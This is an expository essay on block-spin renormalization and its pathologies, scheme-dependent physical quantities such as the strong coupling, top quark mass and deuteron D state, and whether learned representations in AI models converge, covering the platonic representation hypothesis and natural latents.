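Their final value for the leading thermal eigenvalue is 1.591, with a stated error of 0.001. Hasenbusch's is 1.5872, with an error of 0.0003, and the conformal bootstrap calculation in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* gives 1.58737. The tuned value is therefore stable but about 0.2 percent too high, which is nearly four times its stated error.

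In the follow-up, *Monte Carlo renormalization group calculation for the d=3 Ising Model*, Ron, Brandt and Swendsen (2020) find the critical coupling and the magnetic eigenvalue together by requiring that the eigenvalue stop changing from step to step. The coupling was 0.2216547, in agreement with other work. The eigenvalue was 2.4824 on the largest grid, closer to Hasenbusch's 2.4819 than the 2017 value of 2.4829 was. They did not recompute the thermal eigenvalue.

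A second kind of soft rule, in which only the narrowest majorities can lose, gave 2.4828. The two soft rules agreed to within 0.0001, but both values are too high by 0.001. The 2017 paper had named the uncertain critical coupling as the most obvious source of error. That explanation is unlikely for the magnetic eigenvalue, since the 2020 tables show that shifting the coupling by its quoted uncertainty moves the fifth-step value by only about 0.0002.

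### When no couplings exist

The renormalization group equation **K′** = R(**K**) makes sense only if some set of couplings would produce the distribution of the block spins. In the late 1970s Robert Griffiths and Paul Pearce noticed that the formulas for these couplings behaved strangely in parts of the Ising model's phase diagram, and Robert Israel then traced the trouble in one case to the couplings not existing. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* (van Enter, Fernández and Sokal, 1992) proves that the couplings can fail to exist under many of the standard rules. The paper allows couplings of any range among any number of spins, provided the total strength of the couplings involving any one spin is finite. Mathematicians call a distribution that such couplings produce a Gibbs measure.

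Decimation on the square grid shows how the couplings can fail to exist. Suppose the kept spins happen to form a checkerboard of plus and minus, with the discarded spins marked a and o:

```
+  a  -  a  +
a  o  a  o  a
-  a  +  a  -
a  o  a  o  a
+  a  -  a  +
```

Every a lies between one plus and one minus, whose effects on it cancel. It also links two o's, and summing over it leaves a coupling of ½ ln cosh 2K between them, as in the one-dimensional chain. The o's therefore form a square-grid Ising magnet, which orders when ½ ln cosh 2K exceeds 0.4407. This requires K above 0.764, a much lower temperature than the original critical point.

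At such temperatures nearly all the o's point the same way, and distant kept spins can determine which way. If the kept spins beyond some great distance are all plus, the o's lean toward plus, and so does a kept spin in the middle whose value we leave open. If those distant spins are all minus, both lean toward minus. The influence travels through the discarded spins even though every kept spin in between is fixed. Well-behaved couplings cannot produce this, because under them the influence of distant spins fades once everything in between is fixed. A perfect checkerboard has probability zero on an infinite grid, but patterns that match it over a large square have a small positive probability, which is enough for the proof.

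van Enter and colleagues proved that such failures occur at low temperature in two or more dimensions for decimation with any spacing, for Kadanoff's soft majority rule and for block averages with an even block size. For the ordinary majority rule they managed it on the square grid with blocks of seven by seven, but not with two by two or three by three, and they regard the obstacle there as technical. They also proved a more reassuring result. Wherever the new couplings exist, they are unique and depend continuously on the old ones. This rules out the sudden jumps that several groups thought they had seen in simulations.

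We could find η by following the distribution, which always exists, instead of the couplings, because η concerns only the critical point. But ν depends on how the magnet responds to a change of temperature, and temperature enters the theory through a coupling.

Most of the proven failures are at low temperature, but critical exponents concern the critical point, where little is certain. In *Renormalization group maps for Ising models in lattice-gas variables*, Kennedy (2018) reports that mathematicians have shown the first step from the critical Ising model is well defined for a few grids and rules, and he calls the amount of rigorous progress "embarrassing". In his review, van Enter also lists counterexamples in which a rule turns a critical magnet into a distribution that no well-behaved couplings describe.

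Kennedy also computed what one majority step with two-by-two blocks does to the critical square-grid model. Writing the spins as 0 and 1, he found at least 1,223 couplings larger than 0.001, and their sizes halve only about every 850 terms. This suggests that a few couplings are not enough, at least for describing the coarse-grained magnet. When the spins were written as +1 and −1, the values of individual couplings also varied considerably with the truncation method.

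In *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space*, Arz (2026) avoids the problem of missing couplings by working with a sequence of increasingly large finite grids. On a finite grid, any distribution that gives every arrangement a positive probability corresponds to a set of couplings. Arz proves that, for a broad class of interactions, a coarse-graining step has a well-defined limit as the grids grow, and that this limit maps the class continuously into itself. It is not yet known whether this framework contains a nontrivial fixed point.

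### Does blocking explain universality?

The philosopher Alexander Franklin argues in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality* (2018) that block-spin methods, even where they predict critical exponents correctly, don't explain why different systems share them. In his view, an explanation has to identify something that fluids and magnets have in common and show that it is sufficient for the shared exponents. Deriving the same exponents separately for each system would leave their agreement looking like a coincidence.

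Block-spin calculations start from the Ising model, which physicists designed for magnets. They can show that certain couplings in this model are irrelevant. This doesn't show that a fluid, with quite different molecules and forces, behaves in the same way, and treating the fluid as an Ising model from the start assumes universality. Franklin knows the standard translation between fluids and the Ising model, but he replies that the explanation then comes from the translation instead of the renormalization group, and that the translation does not extend to other universality classes.

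He thinks the field version does better. It starts from a general energy function for an order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two phases, and shows that all but a few possible terms are irrelevant. The result applies to any system with the right dimension and symmetry, whatever its molecules are like.

Franklin also rejects the idea that the blocking rule could be the common element. He argues that physicists cut the couplings back to their original form after each step, so the exponents depend on the model they started from. This is the weakest part of his argument, because the Monte Carlo calculations above don't do that. Ron and colleagues apply the rule to simulated spins, which carry the effects of all the couplings. They truncate only the matrix from which they calculate the eigenvalues. Moreover, in the exact theory a rule acts on a space that contains every well-behaved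 set of couplings, not only the nearest-neighbor magnet. If the critical fixed point exists in that space, its exponents apply to every set of couplings that flows to it.

That condition is far from certain, and the reply also needs a reason to think that real fluids flow to the same fixed point. But Franklin concedes that the field version also has a gap, since nobody can in practice write down the irrelevant terms that distinguish one real fluid from another. He also does not rule out a block-spin explanation in principle. The field version has a general criterion for what is irrelevant, whereas block-spin methods have mostly numerical evidence, collected one model and one rule at a time. His argument is persuasive as a description of what physicists have shown so far, but less persuasive as a case against blocking itself.

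### Conditions for an acceptable rule

Arz requires a block rule to treat plus and minus spins alike, respect the rotations and reflections of the block, and assign valid probabilities to the two values of the block spin. Changing a minus spin to a plus inside the block must also never make a plus block spin less likely.

Anyone can check these conditions from the rule's table of probabilities, but they do not determine whether the rule gives the right exponents. The random rule with equal weights satisfies all three conditions but loses the critical correlations. Voting with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 preserves those correlations even though it breaks the symmetry of the block.

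Two harder conditions matter more. First, once we fix the block spins, the original spins must behave like a magnet above its critical temperature, even if the magnet as a whole is critical. Kennedy calls this a key tenet of the renormalization group. The checkerboard breaks this condition at low temperature, which is why decimation has no couplings there. Second, the rule must be faithful, meaning that repeated steps from the critical point must lead to a fixed point whose correlations are nonzero and fall off with the right exponents. Physicists know of no general test for faithfulness, so they rely on simulations.

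The rule must also suit the kind of order in the system. van Enter and colleagues quote Michael Fisher, who wrote that a good renormalization group must be "apt" for the problem and must "focus" on the critical phenomena of interest. In an antiferromagnet, neighboring spins favor opposite signs, and the fully ordered state is a checkerboard. Every two-by-two block then contains two pluses and two minuses, so the majority rule always ties and picks each block's sign at random, which destroys the order. J. M. J. van Leeuwen solved this by redesigning the blocks to keep the plus and minus sites of the checkerboard separate.

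## Physical quantities that are fixed by convention

Many numbers in physics reference works depend on the scheme used to define a theory's parameters. The top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, has a mass of 172.5 GeV under one definition and 162.7 GeV under another, and both are correct. (The GeV is a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass. A proton has a mass of a little less than one GeV.) Anyone who knows which scheme a number uses can convert it to another scheme, but forgetting the scheme can lead to false conclusions.

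### The strong coupling

The strong coupling measures the strength of the force between quarks and gluons, the constituents of protons and neutrons. Calculations of this force produce infinite terms, which physicists absorb into the definition of the coupling. They can absorb any finite amount along with the infinite part, so the definition is partly a convention. The usual convention is modified minimal subtraction, or MS-bar, which absorbs the infinite part and one fixed constant.

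Let a be the coupling and μ the energy. Huston, Rabbertz and Zanderighi (2021), in *Quantum Chromodynamics*, write the flow as

da/d(ln μ²) = −(b₀a² + b₁a³ + b₂a⁴ + …).

The minus sign means the force weakens at high energy. High energy corresponds to short distance, so this flow runs opposite to coarse-graining. With five types of quark light enough to count, b₀ is 0.610, b₁ is 0.245 and b₂, in the MS-bar scheme, is 0.091.

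Suppose a second physicist absorbs a different finite amount, so that her coupling is a′ = a + ca², with the same constant c at every energy. By the chain rule, her flow is the old one multiplied by 1 + 2ca:

da′/d(ln μ²) = −[b₀a² + (b₁ + 2cb₀)a³ + (b₂ + 2cb₁)a⁴ + …].

This still contains the old coupling. Solving for it gives a = a′ − ca′² + 2c²a′³ − …, and therefore a² = a′² − 2ca′³ + 5c²a′⁴ and a³ = a′³ − 3ca′⁴, up to higher powers. Substituting these, we get

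da′/d(ln μ²) = −[b₀a′² + b₁a′³ + (b₂ − cb₁ − c²b₀)a′⁴ + …].

In the cubic term, the 2cb₀ from the chain rule cancels the −2cb₀ from the substitution, so b₁ survives along with b₀. The next coefficient has no such luck. With c = 1 it goes from 0.091 to −0.764, which isn't even the same sign. (The one-coupling example used earlier kept only its first coefficient, because its flow began with a linear term.)

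To convert between schemes, physicists calculate one measurable quantity in both and choose c so that the results agree. Every other prediction must then agree too. For example, electrons and positrons can annihilate into particles made of quarks or into muons, and the strong force raises the ratio of the first outcome to the second by a fraction δ. If we ignore the Z boson, Huston and colleagues' formula starts δ = a/π + 1.41(a/π)². In the scheme with c = 1 it becomes δ = a′/π − 0.175a′². A coupling of 0.118 in the first scheme is 0.132 in the second, a difference of 12 percent, but the values of δ are 0.0395 and 0.0389. The small remaining gap comes from leaving out the later terms.

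The two physicists can also convert exactly between their values of Λ, an energy that fixes the coupling at all other energies. To leading order, the flow gives a = 1/[b₀ ln(μ²/Λ²)]. Since 1/a′ = 1/a − c plus terms that vanish at high energy, the second physicist's value is Λ′ = Λe^(c/2b₀), or 2.27Λ for c = 1. No higher-order correction changes this factor.

In *High-precision calculation of the quark–gluon coupling from lattice QCD*, Dalla Brida, Höllwieser and colleagues (2026) simulated quarks and gluons on a grid, in schemes where the energy is one divided by the size of the simulated box. At 4.4 GeV, the coupling was 0.160 in one of these schemes, while the MS-bar coupling calculated from their final Λ is about 0.21. After converting to MS-bar, they obtained 0.11876 ± 0.00058 at the mass of the Z boson, the customary reference energy. *PDG αs update 2025* (Rabbertz, 2025) reports that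 the official world average is unchanged at 0.1180 ± 0.0009. We can say that the two results agree only because both refer to the same scheme and energy.

### The mass of the top quark

A physicist can in principle isolate an electron and weigh it, but quarks never appear alone, so the meaning of a quark's mass is less obvious. The pole mass is the value at which the formula for a quark's motion through space diverges, and is closest to the everyday idea of mass. Physicists treat the MS-bar mass as another coupling, which changes with energy. For a heavy quark, they usually quote it at an energy equal to the mass itself.

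Canelli, Knue and Maltoni (2025), in *Top Quark*, give the conversion as

pole mass = MS-bar mass × (1 + 0.4244a + 0.8345a² + 2.375a³ + 8.49a⁴),

where a is the strong coupling at the top quark's mass, 0.1088. Starting from an MS-bar mass of 162.69 GeV, the four corrections add 7.51, 1.61, 0.50 and 0.19 GeV, which brings the pole mass to 172.5 GeV.

The corrections have shrunk so far, but the series eventually diverges. Beneke, Marquard and colleagues (2016), in *On the ultimate uncertainty of the top quark pole mass*, estimate that this divergence leaves the pole mass uncertain by about 0.11 GeV, however many terms one calculates. *Theory Summary* (2016) connects this to the absence of free quarks. So the pole mass, the definition that sounds more physical, is the one with a built-in uncertainty, although that uncertainty is less than a thousandth of the mass.

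Experimenters most often report a third number, which they get by adjusting the mass in a simulation program until the simulated collision debris matches the real debris. Combining such measurements from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) gives 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV. Canelli and colleagues expect this to differ from the pole mass by about 0.5 GeV, because of long-distance effects that the programs only model. That difference would be larger than the quoted error.

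Mixing definitions can reverse a conclusion. According to Canelli and colleagues, if the top quark's mass is above 171 GeV, the Higgs field's interaction with itself turns negative at extremely high energies and the vacuum is not fully stable. Someone who compared 162.7 GeV with that threshold would conclude that the vacuum is stable, even though the two values, each correct in its own scheme, can't be compared directly.

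### The D state of the deuteron

The deuteron is a nucleus made of one proton and one neutron, mostly in an S state, which has no orbital angular momentum. A pure S state would be spherical, but the deuteron is slightly elongated, so its wave function must also contain some D state, which has two units of orbital angular momentum. If w(r) is the D-state part of the wave function at separation r, the D-state probability is the integral of w² over all separations.

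*Deuteron properties from muonic atom spectroscopy* (2016) states that the deuteron's D-state probability still cannot be measured directly, and that one of the earliest studies of nuclear forces put it anywhere between 2 and 6 percent. Furnstahl and Schwenk (2010), in *How should one formulate, extract, and interpret 'non-observables' for nuclei?*, put the theoretical uncertainty at roughly a factor of two.

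Better data would not remove this uncertainty. We can change variables so that the wave function changes only when the proton and neutron are close together. If we change the force and the formulas for all measured quantities to match, every prediction stays the same, but the D-state probability changes. *On the two remaining issues in the gauge-invariant decomposition problem* (2014) cites an explicit demonstration that the probability can change drastically while the binding energy stays the same.

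Suppose, as a simplification, that there were only one possible S state and one possible D state. We could draw them as perpendicular axes, and a D-state probability of 4 percent would put the deuteron 11.5 degrees from the S axis. Rotating the axes by only three degrees would change that probability to 2.2 or 6.3 percent, depending on the direction.

*Hadronic Parity Violation* estimates the deuteron's D-state probability from its magnetic moment. It adds up the contributions of the proton, the neutron and their orbital motion, compares the total with the measured value and finds a probability of about 4 percent. As the paper acknowledges, the calculation leaves out the contribution from particles that pass between the proton and the neutron. The size of that contribution depends on the same choice of variables as the D-state probability, so the measured magnetic moment does not determine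 the probability independently of that choice.

Far apart, the proton and neutron no longer feel the nuclear force, and the ratio of the D-state part to the S-state part takes a fixed form:

w(r)/u(r) = η[1 + 3/(γr) + 3/(γr)²].

Here u is the S-state part and the binding energy determines γ. No change of variables at short distance can alter η, the asymptotic D/S ratio. According to *Model for asymptotic $D$-state parameters of light nuclei*, the physicist Amado proposed using η as the experimental measure of the D state. *The deuteron* lists a measured value of 0.0256 ± 0.0004. Two models of the nuclear force in *Covariant spectator theory of np scattering* (2010) give 0.0262 and 0.0263, both within two standard errors of the measured value.

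We can't calculate the D-state probability from η, because the formula above holds only at large separations and extending it to zero separation makes the integral infinite. The probability is still usable if the potential it came from is stated. *Deuteron properties from muonic atom spectroscopy* uses the measured radius of the deuteron to determine the probability separately for a given potential.

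### The Higgs mass and the naturalness dispute

Many physicists expected the LHC to find new particles besides the Higgs boson, and one of their main reasons was an argument about the Higgs boson's mass. In its best-known form, the argument includes quantum fluctuations only up to some cutoff energy E. The physical mass m_H is then given by

m_H² = m₀² − (y²/8π²)E² + …,

where m₀ is a "bare" mass and y is the Higgs boson's coupling to the top quark. The physical mass is of order 100 GeV. If E is 10¹⁹ GeV, the energy at which gravity becomes important, the two terms on the right have to cancel to about 34 decimal places. Such a coincidence seemed unlikely. New particles within the collider's reach would have made it unnecessary, but none turned up.

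Rosaler (2022), in *Dogmas of Effective Field Theory*, argues that the reasoning was wrong from the start. The cutoff is a device for making a calculation finite, and other devices give the same predictions without any E² term, so the cancellation is an artifact of the method. He also argues that every version of the argument that predicted new particles at the LHC has the same flaw.

Defenders have an answer to the first point, which is to drop the cutoff. Suppose a light particle interacts with a much heavier one of mass M, with coupling g. In the MS-bar scheme, the light particle's squared mass is m² in the full theory and m̃² in a simpler theory that leaves out the heavy particle. Choosing μ = M, one finds

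m̃² = m² − (4g²/16π²)M².

If g = 1 and M = 100m̃, the last term is 253m̃², so m² has to be 254m̃², and nearly all of it cancels. *The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025) describes a measure of such sensitivity that Barbieri and Giudice proposed in 1988. It is the percentage change in an output per one percent change in an input, and it should not exceed 10, but here it is 254.

Rosaler replies that this exchanges one scheme for another. Both masses in the equation are MS-bar masses. If we define them as pole masses instead, the predictions stay the same, but the light particle has the same mass in both theories, the M² term is gone and the sensitivity is 1.

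Some defenders say that the cutoff is real. A theory that treats a crystal as a continuous medium stops working at the scale of the spacing between its atoms. They suggest that the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, may also stop working at some energy, and that its parameters at that energy would then be the fundamental ones. Rosaler accepts this argument for crystals. For particles, he says that the energy at which a theory fails is a fact about the world, but the cutoff in a calculation can be moved without affecting any result. He compares the belief in one true set of parameters to the nineteenth-century belief in the ether, which singled out a state of absolute rest that was not needed to explain any experiment.

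A more philosophical defense appeals to the autonomy of scales. We can calculate the Moon's orbit without knowing what its quarks are doing, and a Higgs mass that depends delicately on unknown high-energy physics seems to threaten this independence. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) argues that the expectation of autonomy is more than a matter of taste, because it comes from the logic of effective theories, which describe only a limited range of energies. But it concedes that this logic does not guarantee autonomy. Rosaler points out that the Standard Model works very well at the collider's energies even though nobody knows what lies beyond it, so autonomy in the useful sense has survived. *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass* (2024) disagrees about the physics, arguing that the quantum corrections are physically real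 and that autonomy does break down.

Calling the cancellation "unlikely" requires a probability distribution over the parameters. A distribution that is uniform in m² is not uniform in m, so the choice of parameters also affects the probability.

Rosaler's case against the usual argument seems strong, because a large cancellation in one scheme is not evidence of anything if it disappears in an equally good one. But the pole-mass scheme removes the cancellation by taking the light particle's mass as an input, so it can't explain why that mass is small. A better version of the argument would use a sensitivity between measurable quantities, which doesn't depend on the scheme. For example, an experimenter who wants a very long correlation length in a magnet has to set the temperature very precisely. If a deeper theory derived the Higgs mass from other measurable quantities, one could ask whether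 they also had to be set very precisely. Without such a theory, the claim that they do is a guess about undiscovered physics.

### Invariant, translatable or artifact

Quark masses provide an example of each kind of quantity. *Quark Masses* (Barnett, Lellouch and Manohar, 2023) gives 92.74 MeV for the strange quark and 3.397 MeV for the average of the up and down quarks, in the MS-bar scheme at 2 GeV (2,000 MeV). Another scheme would change both masses by the same factor, so the masses are conventional but translatable, and their ratio, 27.30, is invariant. Older models of the proton gave the up and down quarks about 350 MeV each, roughly a hundred times the MS-bar average. That figure is an artifact because it makes sense only inside those models and no formula connects it to the MS-bar masses.

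| Class | What happens in another scheme | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The value stays the same, apart from truncation errors | critical exponents, quark mass ratios, the asymptotic D/S ratio |
| Conventional but translatable | The value changes, and a formula derived from the two definitions gives the new one | the strong coupling, the top quark's mass |
| Artifact | The value changes or disappears, and no such formula accounts for it | masses from the older quark models, fixed points that exist only in a truncation |

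The formula in the second row has to be derived from the definitions, because one can always fit a formula that turns one number into another, so a fit would prove nothing. A proper conversion also has to leave every measurable prediction unchanged, as the change of coupling did for electron-positron annihilation.

A quantity is invariant only under a stated set of changes. The ratio of the strange quark's mass to the masses of the lighter quarks is exactly invariant only if we ignore electromagnetism, because the up quark has a different electric charge from the others. We can translate the D-state probability from one potential to another if we know the change of variables that links them. When different groups have fitted the potentials separately, we may not know it, and then there is little point in comparing the two percentages.

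The distinction is useful for finding mistakes. Barnett and colleagues compared two simulations, both with four types of quark, that gave inconsistent values for the average mass of the up and down quarks. The ratio of the strange quark's mass to that average was consistent across the same family of simulations. An error in a conversion factor would cancel in the ratio, so Barnett and colleagues suspect that at least one group got its conversion or its grid spacing wrong.

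A claim about a quantity can fail the test even when the quantity itself passes. The MS-bar mass of a light particle can be translated into other schemes, but the statement that this mass requires a delicate cancellation is true in the MS-bar scheme and false in the pole-mass scheme. If Rosaler is right that neither scheme is privileged, the statement is an artifact of the choice of scheme.

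## The view that capable models converge on one representation

If learned concepts were like quark masses, two models could have different concepts and a formula would convert between them. Huh and colleagues expect closer agreement than this. They think that as models improve, their tables of similarities between inputs will become the same, leaving almost nothing to translate. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis leads to a related prediction through different reasoning, and it now comes with a theorem about when one mind's concepts can be computed from another's.

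### Three pressures on a trained network

Huh and colleagues think that training on many tasks pushes networks toward the same representation. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on ear shape, fur texture or even the furniture in the background. If it also has to judge distances, name breeds and predict what the animal will do next, most of these shortcuts stop working. In general, fewer representations work well enough for a long list of tasks than for part of it. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text involves a very large number of tasks.

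Larger model size is another pressure toward convergence. If one representation is the best possible for some training goal, two small networks may be unable to express it and end up with different approximations, while two large ones can both get close to it, even if their designs differ.

But a large network can also fit the same data in many ways, some of them very complicated. Huh and colleagues answer that networks are biased toward simple fits, and that this bias grows with network size. They attribute part of the bias to the penalty developers often place on large weights, but say that some of it exists even without such a penalty.

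These pressures are plausible, and together they shrink the set of likely representations, but it's much less clear that they shrink it to one. The argument from size relies on there being a best representation, and what counts as simple presumably varies with the network's design. Extra tasks can't fix the table of similarities on their own, because later layers can undo a stretch that changes it, so something else has to determine which stretched version the network learns.

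### Similarity as co-occurrence

The training goal can determine that choice, at least in the idealized world that Huh and colleagues analyze. Their world is a sequence of separate events, and a photograph or a word is an observation of one event. Every event has exactly one photograph and one word, and no two events share either, so an observation never loses information.

Their learner is contrastive, which means that it learns by telling real pairs from fake ones. A real pair is two observations that occurred close together in time, and a fake pair is two observations picked at random. The learner assigns a vector to each observation and uses the inner product of two vectors as its estimate of the log odds that the pair is real. If half of the pairs are real, the best possible estimate is

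f(a) · f(b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a real pair consists of a and b, and P(a)P(b) is the same probability for a fake pair. The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is positive for observations that occur together more often than chance and negative for those that occur together less often.

Take a world with four equally common events: beach, waves, snow and skiers.

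| Pair | Real | Fake | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beach, beach | 0.12 | 0.0625 | 1.92 | 0.65 |
| beach, waves | 0.08 | 0.0625 | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| beach, snow | 0.025 | 0.0625 | 0.40 | −0.92 |

Snow and skiers go together just as beach and waves do, and every pairing of a seaside event with a winter one is as rare as beach and snow. If we add 0.23 to every PMI, the following vectors reproduce the whole table, up to rounding:

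```
beach    ( 0.83,  0.45,  0   )
waves    ( 0.83, -0.45,  0   )
snow     (-0.83,  0,     0.45)
skiers   (-0.83,  0,    -0.45)
```

The first coordinate separates seaside from winter, although nobody told the learner about either. A learner that sees only photographs will learn these vectors or a rotated copy of them. So will a learner that sees only words, because the words for beach and waves occur together exactly as often as beaches and waves do in the photographs. The two learners share no data but end up with the same similarities between vectors.

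The constant of 0.23 is needed because inner products cannot reproduce every table. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the world is smooth enough, but their smoothness condition is strict. With 1,000 events whose ratios with one another differ by at most 1 percent, an event's ratio with itself would have to be about 21,000 times the smallest of the others. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the four-event world violates it and still has a suitable constant. The proof therefore covers few realistic worlds, though the result may well hold in many more.

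They also tried the idea on real data, using colors. They sampled 300,000 pixel colors from small photographs, computed how often different colors occur within four pixels of each other, and arranged the colors so that those with high PMI lay close together. They made a second arrangement from the vectors that language models assign to sentences about 20 color words. Both arrangements roughly matched the standard map of how people perceive color. Color is a favorable case, though, since both photographs and text contain plenty of information about it.

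### When observation is itself a coarse-graining

Real observations lose information. Suppose one caption writer uses the word "coast" for both beach and waves, and another uses "water" for both waves and snow. We can train a perfect contrastive learner on each writer's captions and look up the similarity it ends up with for each pair of events:

| Pair of events | Photographs | "Coast" writer | "Water" writer |
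|---|---|---|---|
| beach, waves | 0.25 | 0.47 | −0.17 |
| beach, snow | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.17 |
| waves, snow | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.15 |
| beach, skiers | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

One learner treats waves and snow as almost completely dissimilar, while the other treats them as the same thing. More data or a bigger network would not make the learners agree, because both are already perfect. The writers' vocabularies act like two block-spin rules, and the similarities depend on which one is used.

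Part of the argument still holds, because all learners that read the same writer converge with one another. The tables are also related, since the ratio for a merged word is the average of the ratios for the events it covers, weighted by how common each event is. Anyone with the photographic table can therefore calculate both writers' tables, but neither writer's table is enough to calculate the other's.

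Huh and colleagues concede that their proof requires observations that lose no information. They ask whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could show that someone believes in freedom of speech. As a first step toward a better version, they suggest that the information shared by two models' inputs and the models' capacity limit how closely their representations will agree. In the example, each writer's captions contain 1.5 bits of information about an event, and the two writers' captions have 1 bit in common.

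A small experiment supports the cap. Huh and colleagues took photographs with very detailed captions and had a language model shorten the captions to various lengths. They then compared language models' representations of the captions with vision models' representations of the photographs. The representations matched better when the captions were longer.

They also concede that they don't yet see the same convergence in robotics, and that a system built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality. They add that AI developers copy one another, use similar hardware and often want systems that reason like people, so models could converge for social reasons. This is awkward for the hypothesis because those causes would produce the same agreement among today's models even if a shared reality played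 no part.

Critics also question what the models are supposed to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. The PMI table resolves this objection only for the idealized world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models converge to. Others dispute the evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-analyzes the measurements, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that overlap between near neighbors is much weaker than the agreement the hypothesis claims.

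### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, do without vectors and similarities. They treat a concept as a latent variable, which is something a model does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world and Λ a latent variable. They impose two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

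Mediation means that once we know Λ, learning one part gives us no more information about the other. H(Λ | X₁) is the average number of bits someone who knows X₁ would still need to specify Λ, so redundancy means that either part alone reveals Λ. For example, in a photograph of a red bicycle, almost any small patch of the frame reveals the bicycle's color. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. When a latent contains a lot of information, mediation is easy to satisfy but redundancy is hard.

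Their main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. The exact case has a short proof. If Λ′ is redundant, we can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. Once we fix the value of a mediator Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are also independent. Independent quantities are certain to agree only if both are constant, so once we know Λ, Λ′ can have only one value.

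Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a mediator to explain how the two are connected. If Alice's mediator is a natural latent, it is redundant, so by the theorem it is a function of any mediator Bob might choose. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ itself as his mediator, because X₁ trivially accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. To guarantee a translation in both cases, Alice's mediator must be calculable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means. Natural latents are therefore the only mediators with a guaranteed translation.

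If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem therefore makes the concepts translatable, as quark masses are between schemes, but not necessarily identical. This is a weaker claim than the platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that different models will represent the same similarities between inputs. The theorem also doesn't show whether the translation is easy to find.

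In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The bias is an exact mediator, because once we know it, one batch doesn't help predict the other. The winning side is nearly redundant, since both batches will usually have the same winner. The winners may differ if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6 percent of the possible biases, and there the winner carries up to one bit of information. So the redundancy error should be roughly 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

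The theorem allows for such errors. Given the mediator, the uncertainty about the redundant variable is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is about 0.12 bits, so anyone who can explain Carol's tosses with any exact mediator can also almost always tell which side won.

The winning side is still not a natural latent. After a batch with 900 heads, we expect about 900 in the next one, and knowing only that heads won loses this information. The exact bias is too detailed to be a natural latent, because no batch determines all of its decimals. A suitably rounded bias nearly meets both conditions. Coarser rounding improves redundancy but worsens mediation, so someone has to decide how much of each error to accept.

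### Different details, same large-scale description

People who hold this view see universality as an encouraging precedent. Water's critical exponents don't depend on its chemistry, and the concepts a network learns might similarly not depend on its design or its random starting weights.

In Wentworth's version, the loss of detail happens in the world itself. An earlier essay, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, uses a gas as its example. Chaos quickly wipes out almost all information about where the molecules were, but their average energy survives and is a natural latent between the state of the gas now and its state later. Temperature is also a natural latent between distant regions of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it precisely from any one region, and once we know it, the regions are almost independent.

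Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions, rather than theorems, for why very different minds might settle on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a predictor that can pass along only a little information does well to keep it and discard the rest. It is also the largest redundant variable, which suits a system that must not depend too much on any single input.

The essay on concepts also treats the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. This is a big step from temperature, because a conservation law keeps the energy of a gas constant, and nobody has derived anything comparable for dogs.

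### Whether natural latents exist

The two caption writers show why exact natural latents are rare. The only question both can always answer is whether an event was skiers. The answer carries 0.81 bits, but their captions share 1 bit. Among the other three events, one writer's caption still helps predict the other's, so mediation fails.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects this to older work in information theory, which has two measures of what a pair of variables have in common. The Gács–Körner measure is the most information that each variable can determine alone, here the 0.81 bits. Wyner's measure is the least information that, once known, makes the two variables independent, here more than 1 bit. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal. They differ for most distributions, including all Gaussian ones except degenerate cases.

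*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) describes two people watching a room through cameras in opposite corners, and finds that one percent noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. Suppose each camera shows whether a lamp is on, and one of them is wrong one time in a hundred. Then there is no variable that both people can determine with certainty from their own feeds, apart from trivial ones that never change. But if the lamp is on half the time, the person with the faulty feed lacks only about 0.08 bits of information about whether it is on, so the feed is good enough for most purposes. The theory therefore still works with noisy observations, as long as approximate latents are acceptable.

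The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is less robust to approximation. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell consider two strings of a million bits each. One agent is almost certain that the second string is a copy of the first, while the other is almost certain that the strings are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. By the usual measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit string, and the second's is empty.

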